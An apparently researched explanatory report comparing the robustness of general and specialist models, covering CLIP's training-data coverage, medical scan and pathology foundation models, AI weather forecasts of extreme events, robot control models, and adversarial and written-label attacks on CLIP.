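The most direct way to test the coverage explanation is to remove the covered examples and retrain. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) first presents evidence that coverage matters, using a CLIP model to measure how similar two images look in content and style. CLIP got 35% of test sketches right when nothing in LAION resembled them closely, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-copy in LAION, but only 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set.

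They then removed the advantage LAION had over ImageNet:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
3. They trained a new CLIP model on the remaining data.

Training images were deleted so that the tests were no closer to the remaining data than they are to ImageNet. For ImageNet-Sketch, deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million images lowered accuracy from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, deleting 5.7 million lowered it from 72.9% to 69.5%. On ObjectNet, accuracy hardly changed.

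An ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to get only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so 44.8% was still very high. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies were a factor in CLIP's performance but not the main one. But they noted that their method had left many drawings in the data. For a test sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

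### Removing a whole style of image

A year later, Mayilvahanan and several of the same colleagues returned to this problem in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), this time removing the whole style. They sorted all of LAION into "natural" images, mostly photographs, and "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. To do this, they labelled 19,000 of the images by hand and trained classifiers on them. They set the classifiers to be strict, so that about 98% of the images in each group belonged there.

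This gave them LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, because many that were meant to contain photographs also contained drawings, and vice versa. Then they trained CLIP models of the same design on several sets of 57 million images each.

| Training set | Average accuracy on natural images (%) | Average accuracy on renditions (%) |
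|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural images with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings fell from 39.6% to 17.8% when its training data included none, but it did no worse on natural images. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so training on more photographs doesn't seem to solve the problem.

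The two studies are compatible because they removed different images from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that the data from their 2023 study still contained at least 11 million renditions. CLIP can apparently do well on a sketch of a dog without having seen a very similar sketch, as long as it has seen many other sketches. It does much worse if it has seen almost no drawings. So its robustness depends heavily on training examples of the same general kind, but not on memorizing the tests.

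CLIP's robustness may not be all coverage, for two reasons. First, training on photographs helped somewhat with drawings. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models that started with more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Second, the model trained only on natural images had about as much effective robustness as other LAION models on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, which consist of photographs. Its training data probably included more backgrounds and camera angles than ImageNet does, but none of these studies removed all the photographs taken from unusual angles to test whether they mattered. Mayilvahanan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it isn't even clear how to define the relevant kind of image for some of these tests. The choice between coverage and understanding therefore remains more open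 for household objects in odd positions than for drawings.

### Learning a new style from other styles

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much varied training helps with a style the model has never seen. The researchers trained small CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions photographs plus different combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the total amount of data about the same and always tested on categories they had set aside.

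A model trained almost entirely on photographs got 19.5% of the test sketches right. A model trained on every other style but no sketches got 30.1%, and one that had also trained on sketches of the test categories got 44.3%. Training on other styles therefore closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first model and the last. The model did generalize to a style it hadn't seen, but it fell well short of full competence. Even the varied mixtures failed on quick doodles.

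Partial coverage sometimes lowered accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some categories to the most varied training mixture, accuracy on sketches of the other categories fell slightly, from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, treating any sketch as one of the categories it had seen sketched. For example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats might label a sketch of a dog as a cat. When they replaced the added sketches with sketches of things that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

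Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These became more robust when the styles were more varied, as Fang and colleagues' results would suggest, but CLIP consistently did better. CLIP's training method may therefore still matter.

### Spurious correlations in CLIP

Broad data can contain spurious correlations too. Most web pictures of polar bears probably show snow, and collecting more pictures from the web won't necessarily change that. A model that understood what a polar bear is would rely less on the snow to recognize one.

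Waterbirds is a standard test of this. Its creators cut birds out of photographs and placed them on land or sea backgrounds, as *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reported that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water. CLIP was also more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, a related model trained on 12 million image-text pairs instead of 400 million. So a much larger training set didn't stop CLIP from being sensitive to the background.

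The pasted birds look artificial, and other standard tests were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore built CounterAnimal, a test aimed at CLIP, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background on which a CLIP model did best, and the "hard" group contains those with the background on which it did worst. They kept only the animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. This left 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

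The CLIP model used for this selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Its overall accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. OpenAI's model with the same architecture fell from 69.1% to 45.6%. ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models that scored similarly on the easy photographs, the opposite of the result on most of the 2021 tests.

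That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose the photographs according to a CLIP model's mistakes. That model had the largest drop of all the CLIP models they tested, about 30 points, as one would expect if the selection caused part of the effect. But models with other architectures and training data had drops of 9 to 24 points, so the effect can't be a quirk of one model. Wang and colleagues intended this bias, and they argue that tests built around ImageNet models' mistakes favour CLIP for a similar reason.

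They also looked at what reduces the problem. Training on 2 billion LAION pairs instead of 400 million hardly helped. For one architecture, the drop went from 20.9 to 20.0 points. This makes sense if a bigger sample of the web reflects the same habits as a smaller one, such as photographing polar bears on snow. Better-filtered data reduced the drop to 14.4 points. Larger models also did better, and the largest one trained on LAION had a drop of 10.6 points.

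In later work, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) question whether CounterAnimal measures the effect of backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, they present a way to find which parts of an image affect CLIP's answer. They group parts of the image that CLIP represents similarly into regions, hide one region at a time, and measure how much the match between the image and the label weakens. They count a mistake as background-driven if the important regions mostly overlap the background.

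One CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors due to the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. About 60% of errors across the whole set were confusions between animals that look alike, such as jaguars and cheetahs. Photographs with different backgrounds also tend to differ in other ways. For example, a flamingo in flight has a different pose from one standing in water.

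Agarwal and colleagues then tested the effect of backgrounds by changing them deliberately. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to put each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen or a railway track. The same CLIP model was on average about 24 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others, though some of it may come from flaws in the editing. Together, the two results suggest that backgrounds matter a lot for some objects, but that a drop in accuracy alone isn't enough to conclude that the background caused it.

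Other evidence is more favourable to CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) traced CLIP's confident answers to individual components inside the model and looked for those that affected a category more than expected. It found over 220 failures, including spurious correlations, confusion over words with two meanings (such as "crane", the bird or the machine), and mistakes caused by text in the picture. CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse at handling ambiguous words and text in images. Larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones.

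These weaknesses may also affect systems that use CLIP as a component. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar failures in MiniGPT4 and LLaVA, two early chat models that accept images. They also cite work linking CLIP's mismatches between images and text to false statements by such models. The assistants of 2026 are much more capable, so these error rates may no longer apply to them, but the mechanism could persist if their image components learn from similar web data.

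### Which explanation fits better?

The evidence favours coverage as the main explanation for robustness to changes of style. CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings when drawings were taken out of its training data. Most of a model's apparent extra robustness also disappeared after controlling for its accuracy on data like its own training data. But models trained on varied data gain something beyond coverage. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, training on paintings and clip art helped models recognize sketches, and in Mayilvahanan and colleagues' first study, CLIP recognized sketches unlike any it had trained on far better than an ImageNet model would.

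The two explanations are also hard to separate. A model that has seen millions of drawings and can identify an object it has never seen drawn has learned something general about how drawings represent things. People learn this way too, and we don't usually attribute their abilities to coverage alone. The disagreement is mostly about how far such learning extends. In these experiments, it extends much further within a familiar kind of image than to a new kind of image.

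Robustness that comes from wide coverage is still useful to someone deciding whether to use a general model. If a shop wants to sort customers' photographs of furniture, it shouldn't matter much whether CLIP understands chairs or was just trained on chairs photographed in a great many ways. Broad training makes unfamiliar inputs rarer, but there is much less evidence that it improves how a model handles them.

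A good score on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in unusual uses. Images from a new kind of medical scanner or of a rare industrial fault may have few equivalents on the web. Rare emergencies are a particular concern because the training data will contain few examples of them and mistakes may be serious.

A developer who controls the training data can test for this by leaving out a whole condition, such as every image from one type of camera, instead of only the images that look most like the test images. Customers of a company that keeps its data private can't do this or use Shi and colleagues' correction. Their best option is probably to measure the model's accuracy on new examples collected where they will use it, including some of the rare cases that worry them most.

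## How do general models and specialists compare on the same job?

A user who has collected such examples can compare a general model and a specialist on them. Researchers have done this in medical imaging and weather forecasting, and in robot control they have tested how well broadly pretrained models perform when conditions change. In medicine and weather, the general model is usually a foundation model trained on data from its own field, not on much of the web as CLIP was.

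### What makes a comparison fair

Researchers should test the general model and the specialist on the same task with the same shifted data. They should report each model's score on that data and how far it falls below the model's score on familiar data. The score under shift matters more to a user, but the drop is better evidence about brittleness.

A fair comparison needs a well-configured specialist, because almost any new model can beat a poorly configured one. The two models should also produce the same kind of output, a requirement at the centre of a dispute about weather forecasts.

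The amount of training is harder to match. *Xaurora* (2026) describes a weather model fine-tuned from a version of Aurora, Microsoft's general weather model. The fine-tuned model clearly outperformed one trained from scratch. But its developers warn that a fairer comparison would give the model trained from scratch as many extra examples as Aurora had in pretraining, which they didn't have the resources to do. The advantage could therefore come mostly from more training rather than broader training.

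### Medical scans

Most medical AI is still specialist. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026) report in *nnFoundation* that more than three-quarters of the 1,400 or so medical AI algorithms that regulators have approved are for radiology, and that developers typically train them from scratch for a single task. Harsy and colleagues instead pretrained two models on 2.1 million CT, MRI and PET scans from 125 sources. The models learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of scans.

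To test robustness, the team fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another, which differed in hospital, scanner, procedure and patients. They did this in seven settings. The models had to outline structures in the scans, and the team scored them with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the model's outline + size of the expert's outline)

Suppose an expert marks 100 small cubes of a scan as tumour and the model marks 80, 72 of which the expert also marked. The Dice score is 2 × 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.8, or 80 points. A perfect match gets 100.

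The table compares the better of the two new models on this task with the same approach trained from scratch and with two earlier radiology foundation models, Merlin and CURIA.

| Model | Dice on familiar data | Dice on the other dataset | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnFoundation | 84.4 | 74.9 | 88.8 |
| Trained from scratch | about 80.5 (calculated from the other two columns) | 70.4 | 87.4 |
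| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 86.7 |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 87.5 |

Pretraining raised the score by about 4 points on familiar data and by 4.5 points under shift. The share of the familiar-data score that the model kept under shift rose by only 1.4 points. Most of the improvement under shift therefore seems to come from the model being better in general, with only a small reduction in brittleness. A hospital would still benefit from the extra 4.5 points.

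The share of its score that a model keeps on new data is misleading by itself. CURIA, for example, kept a slightly larger share than the model trained from scratch, but scored almost 8 points lower on that data.

Pretraining on scans doesn't guarantee an advantage over a good specialist. Harsy and colleagues compared foundation models with a specialist method, nnU-Net, on 34 outlining tasks. nnU-Net adapts a network's design to each dataset and trains the network from scratch. The team's own model beat nnU-Net by 1.9 Dice points on average. None of the earlier foundation models beat it, although published results for several of them had been competitive on narrower sets of tests.

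On one of these tasks, outlining the pancreas, fitting the network's design to the task helped more than pretraining did, and doing both worked best. The scans have much finer detail in some directions than in others. A network with a fixed design scored 56.5 when trained from scratch and 61.8 when pretrained. A specialist nnU-Net adjusted to the shape of the data scored 63.7 without pretraining, and a pretrained model with the same adjustment scored 67.0.

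One of the two pretrained nnFoundation models classified scans worse than the same network trained from scratch. Harsy and colleagues think that pretraining by filling in missing parts of scans taught this type of network about local detail, while classification depends more on the whole image.

Harsy and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains come from the number of scans, their variety, the mix of scan types or the way they cleaned the data. They also didn't test systematically for rare diseases or faulty scans. Partner institutions found that the models helped on their own data too, which makes it less likely that the result depends on how Harsy and colleagues set up their tests.

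*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) looked more closely at the effect of model size, comparing twelve pathology foundation models with two ResNets on microscope images of tissue. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained only a final layer to make simple judgements, such as whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased patch above a random healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

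Yajnik and colleagues first tested each model with the usual random split between training and test images. They then held out whole groups of similar images, so that the test images looked unlike the training images. Scores fell by about 0.07 on average for the medium-sized and large pathology models, and by up to 0.36 for the ResNets and some of the smaller or older pathology models.

The drop in score also depended on how demanding the ordinary test was. It was about 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on PanNuke, where images from the same patients and slides could appear in both training and testing. This overlap probably inflated the ordinary PanNuke scores, which made the drop look bigger.

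Larger models were not reliably better. The correlation between size and AUC on the held-out groups was only 0.22, and performance stopped improving at around 600 million parameters. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that varied data and pretraining within the field matter more than size. Their evidence that size matters little is stronger than their evidence that varied data helps, because they compared existing models and didn't vary the data while keeping the design the same. Their ResNets were also weak stand-ins for specialists, since only the final layer was trained on the task.

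### Clinical questions

Language models that answer clinical questions are harder to compare because a medical model is usually a general model with further training on medical text, so both have had broad pretraining. The cleanest test would be to give medical training to one of two copies of a general model and score both on the same questions. Comparing two companies' products mixes the effect of medical training with the effects of differences in size, age and other training data.

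Exam scores are also weak evidence of robustness. Many medical exam questions are online, so a model's pretraining data may include them and their answers. Testers can check for this by altering familiar questions, for example by reordering the options, replacing the right answer with "none of the others", or changing a detail such as the patient's age so that a different answer becomes correct.

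In a hypothetical example, a medical model scores 88% on the original exam questions and 70% on altered versions, while a general model scores 84% and 74%. The medical model scores higher on the original questions, but the general model scores higher on the altered ones and drops 10 points instead of 18. If the altered questions are harder for everyone, some of each drop comes from that added difficulty, not brittleness. Having doctors answer both versions would help separate the two causes.

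Testing on one kind of altered question isn't enough to judge whether medical tuning makes a model more robust. Boglioni and colleagues found that, for fine-tuned language models, better-than-predicted performance on one shifted test is a poor guide to performance on another. Judging robustness takes scores for both the tuned and untuned copies on the original questions and on several kinds of altered ones. A table of exam results includes only the scores on the original questions.

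### Storms and record heat

Traditional weather forecasts come from physics-based models, which use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather. They are faster and now often more accurate on average. But physics-based models don't depend on past examples in the same way, so they might do better on weather that has never happened before.

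The clearest experiment on unprecedented weather is in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which compares versions of one AI model, FourCastNet, trained on global weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, the researchers removed every training example in which pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so the 25% of examples removed included roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

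The researchers trained another version with 25% of the examples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept, to check whether any failure came from the missing storms or from having less data. They trained each version five times from different starting points and tested them all on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

The version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast their strength. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day, and almost all the forecasts from the full version and the randomly reduced version reached Category 5, though about a day late. The version without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3. The pattern was the same across the 20 storms. When a forecast started after a storm had become stronger than anything in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

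All the versions did about equally well on ordinary global weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones predicted the paths of storms about as well as the full one. An ordinary test would therefore not have revealed the failure. People relying on the forecasts would have had no warning either. Sun and colleagues call this the worst type of error for deciding how to prepare, because people would prepare for a moderate storm and get a devastating one.

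The kind of variety in the training data seems to matter. The data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hectopascals, but these didn't help, probably because their winds and pressure are related differently. Strong cyclones from another ocean helped. Versions trained on these, but not on strong Western Pacific cyclones, predicted that all the tested Pacific storms would intensify, and did about as well as the full version on 3 of 13. This resembles Kempf and colleagues' finding that CLIP learned something about sketches from other styles of picture.

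Other studies also suggest that AI models can go beyond local experience. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI model GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a model that can produce rainstorms more severe than any in its training data. But its developers told it to produce extreme storms, which is easier than recognizing that today's conditions will lead to one.

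Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model and one type of event. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues compared several AI models with HRES, a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They looked for places and times in 2018 and 2020 where temperature or wind broke the record for that place and month. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce many records in neighbouring places.

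Overall, most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. But on record-breaking weather, HRES was better than every AI model at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated both record heat and record cold, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

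Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute this interpretation. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested each give a single forecast, and their training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C and the record is 38°C, the average is 37°C, which is below the record, but a single simulation would exceed the record half the time. The AI model would look bad at forecasting records even if its average came from the exact probabilities.

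Wessel and colleagues therefore compared systems that all produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts from which users can calculate the probability of an event. They tested two Google DeepMind AI models, GenCast and FGN, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics-based forecasts with a standard statistical correction, which weather services usually apply.

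| Ensemble | Improvement in predicting heat records three days ahead (%) | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, uncorrected | 0 (baseline) | 39–45 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14 | 9–16 |
| GenCast | 21 | 11–21 |
| FGN | 24 | 9–17 |

The middle column uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The ranges in the last column cover different forecast lengths. Both AI models beat the physics-based ensemble, and the statistical correction closed part of the gap.

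I think it is reasonable to give this comparison more weight for heat, because it tests both kinds of model on the same task.

It covers only one year, however, and counts any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record. If a model also trained on later years, some of these records may have been within the range of its training data. The study is therefore good evidence that AI models can forecast rare heat, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate.

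The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both AI models tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% on average. Fine-tuning on more detailed weather data hadn't removed this bias. The models' predicted storm strengths were still close to those in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used for pretraining, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

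Google DeepMind and its partners addressed this problem by adding the missing data. They trained a model called WeatherNext Cyclones on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The database is only about 10 megabytes, but it contains the storms' actual wind speeds.

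Previously, global models had been better at predicting a cyclone's path, and specialized regional models better at predicting its strength. This model outperformed the best existing system at each. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 km, against 370 km for the European physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, its wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, the US government's physics-based model designed specifically for cyclones.

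This is a strong result for combining broad weather data with specialist data, although most of the team worked for the model's developer. The specialists are still useful. At longer forecast lengths, the US National Hurricane Center's average of several existing models predicted wind speed better than WeatherNext Cyclones did, and combining the two reduced the error by about 6% on average. The training data included strong storms, so the result is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that a model does badly without them.

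Aurora is the best-known attempt to pretrain a weather model more broadly. Its training data include ERA5, several agencies' operational forecasts, climate simulations and air-quality data (*MAUSAM*, 2025). Aurora's developers then fine-tuned it to forecast air quality, ocean waves and hurricanes as well as weather. Nature Asia reported that it beat seven forecasting centres on every target measured for five-day cyclone paths, and did better on 92% of targets for ten-day weather.

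*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), which introduced Aurora, reports that adding climate simulations and other weather datasets to pretraining made the model more accurate. Comparing Aurora with a narrower model such as GraphCast is weaker evidence about breadth, because Aurora is also much larger, with 1.3 billion parameters to GraphCast's 37 million. Aurora's developers attribute its advantage to size, data and training methods together. These results are about accuracy, and a test of whether breadth makes Aurora less brittle could remove strong cyclones from all of its training sources, as Sun and colleagues did for FourCastNet, and compare how much accuracy each model loses.

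### Robots in a slightly different room

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on broad data and fine-tune it on recordings of a robot doing tasks. Many then test it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects around a kitchen. Models now do so well on the standard version that their scores have little room to improve, according to *See What Matters* (2026).

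*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes the same tasks in seven ways: camera position, the robot's starting position, lighting, background, image noise, object layout and the wording of instructions. In one failure, the model went for the cookies when the instruction referred to a dark-coloured dish.

*RoboSeed* (2026) reports scores on standard and altered tasks for ABot-M0, which uses the general model Qwen3.5-4B. ABot-M0 completed 96.75% of the standard tasks and, without further training, 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones. On tasks that involve a particular goal, its success rate fell from 97.6% to 75.4%. This is a substantial loss, since the altered tasks are small variations on ones the model could nearly always do.

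The average hides large differences between types of change. A model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded 98.3% of the time under new lighting and 93.3% with new backgrounds, but 69.7% when the camera moved and 66.0% when the robot started in a different position. The developers' new method helped most with these last two changes. They had the model express movements relative to what it was looking at instead of in fixed coordinates, because a small change in viewpoint can require very different movement commands for the same action. This change in design helped with a problem that broad pretraining had not solved.

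*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) increases each change in three steps. The table shows how often NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 completed its tasks.

| Change | Mild (%) | Medium (%) | Severe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 61.5 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Typing errors | 61.0 | 56.0 | 42.5 |
| Blurred image | 67.0 | 64.0 | 47.0 |
| Shaking camera | 66.0 | 64.0 | 31.5 |
| Moved camera | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| Errors in the reported position of the robot's hand | 59.5 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

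Rewording made almost no difference, as one would hope from a model with broad language pretraining. Errors in the robot's estimate of its hand position lowered success the most. Text and pictures from the web contain few examples of such errors, so the coverage explanation fits this pattern well, although these tests can't confirm it. Success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the testers added more distracting objects, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

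These scores show that broadly pretrained robot models are still brittle, but not whether they are more or less brittle than specialists, because all three models had broad pretraining. A clean comparison would require training a controller from scratch on the same recordings and testing it on the same altered tasks. Fine-tuning may also have removed some of the robustness the models gained from pretraining, as it did when Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet's labels.

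### Models that are broad within one field

Domain foundation models did best in direct comparisons with specialists in these studies. nnFoundation beat a strong specialist at outlining scans, pathology models lost less performance than ResNets on unfamiliar tissue, and WeatherNext Cyclones beat a dedicated cyclone model. In radiology, where robustness can be estimated separately from accuracy, most of the gain was in accuracy.

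Their developers also relied on specialist methods and data. nnFoundation did best after adjusting to each dataset, and WeatherNext Cyclones needed the small cyclone database. Harsy and colleagues expect developers to use foundation models as a starting point for specialized models rather than as a replacement for specialized work.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of 59 models, most of which predict the properties of molecules, materials or proteins. A representation is the list of numbers a model produces internally to describe an input. On materials like those in the training data, the best models had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations differed from theirs and from each other.

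On molecules very different from the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that carried little information. One materials model also predicted the energy of these molecules less accurately. A chemist who checks several such models against each other could therefore be falsely reassured when they agree on an unusual molecule. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that today's models don't yet capture a universal structure of matter.

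It is less clear whether breadth beyond a field would help. Harsy and colleagues compared radiology models with each other and with models trained from scratch, and Alet and colleagues compared weather models with other weather models. A test in radiology would need to compare two models of the same size and with the same fine-tuning, one pretrained only on scans and the other on scans and web data. The right amount of breadth within radiology is also unknown, since Harsy and colleagues couldn't determine whether a model pretrained only on CT scans would do better on CT tasks than their mixed model.

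## Are general models harder to fool on purpose?

General models don't seem to be harder to fool on purpose. In most of the tests so far, nobody was trying to make the models fail, but an opponent can look for the inputs that a model handles worst and use them every time. CLIP copes well with sketches and odd camera angles, but several kinds of attack fool it more easily than they fool ImageNet classifiers. Specialists can be fooled too, as attacks on the best Go programs have shown.

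### Why a good average says little about the worst case

Researchers often study attacks on image classifiers by letting an attacker change a picture very slightly. In the standard setup, which *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) applies to CLIP, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a fixed budget:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

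Here x is the picture, y is its correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The budget ε limits the change to the picture to a size people don't notice.

A toy classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Each number runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change it by up to 8/255, or about 0.031.

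1. The attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change reduces the total a little, and together they reduce it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.031, or about 4.7.
2. Random noise of the same size raises the total about as often as it lowers it. The changes mostly cancel, and the typical net effect is √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.031, or about 0.012.

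The chosen change therefore moves the total almost 400 times as far as typical noise does. A cat picture with a total of 2 would still be classified correctly under almost any random noise, but the attacker could get it misclassified. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker who can see a network's internals can calculate which way to move each pixel. This helps explain why resistance to noise is so different from resistance to attacks.

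### Small changes to images

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compares CLIP with ImageNet classifiers that have the same network designs. The researchers ran ten standard attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In some attacks, the attacker has full access to the model. In others, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the results, or uses pictures prepared on a different model. The table gives accuracy for one design, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with changes of up to 8/255.

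| Test | ImageNet classifier (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| Pictures prepared on a different model | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| Attacker can only submit pictures | 75.5 | 42.8 |
| Full access, one-step attack | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Full access, attack in several steps | 0.7 | 0 |

An attacker with full access defeats both models, but CLIP fails after a smaller change to the image, typically about 0.001 per pixel value, compared with 0.004 to 0.005 for the ImageNet classifier. An attacker who can only submit pictures lowers the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by about 9 points and CLIP's by about 24.

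CLIP did better against pictures designed to fool a different model. With the ResNet-50 design, these pictures lowered the ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 20 to 28 points and CLIP's by only 6 to 8. One likely reason is that the different model was more like an ImageNet classifier than like CLIP. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) also found that CLIP resisted pictures designed to fool other models. In a quick test, CLIP even beat XCiT-L12, a classifier from a public ranking of attack-resistant models. But that test used a one-step attack, which can make a model look sturdier than it is, as the last two rows of the table show.

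Developers can make CLIP harder to fool by fine-tuning it on images altered to deceive it. According to *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, this resistance carries over to other image collections without further training. So a general model may need this fine-tuning only once, while a developer with ten specialist models would have to fine-tune each one.

Attackers can also target a model's ability to notice unfamiliar inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) used CLIP to tell pictures in CIFAR-100 from those in CIFAR-10. CLIP's AUC was 94.7%, but it fell below 10% when each pixel value was changed by at most 1/255 of its range, so CLIP nearly always ranked the pictures the wrong way round. It was by far the least robust method in the study. A hospital that uses a check like this to send strange scans to a doctor may find it useful for scans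 that are naturally unusual, but shouldn't rely on it if someone is tampering with the scans.

### Written labels

CLIP's broad training also gave it a weakness. It learned to read from pictures and their text, and Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that handwritten words can fool it. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because someone had written "iPod" on a note in the picture. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found CLIP much more vulnerable to added words than ImageNet classifiers, with an average drop of about 35%.

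In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect using real photographs. Nine people photographed 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The team then made a matching set with the writing covered. Each model chose between two answers, the object and the word on the note.

Across 99 CLIP-style models, the notes lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. Guessing would score 50%, so this model chose the note's label more often than the object's.

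Versions of one design scored from 68% to 92% on the photographs with notes, depending on which collection of web images they were trained on. Developers could probably reduce errors by choosing training data with this problem in mind.

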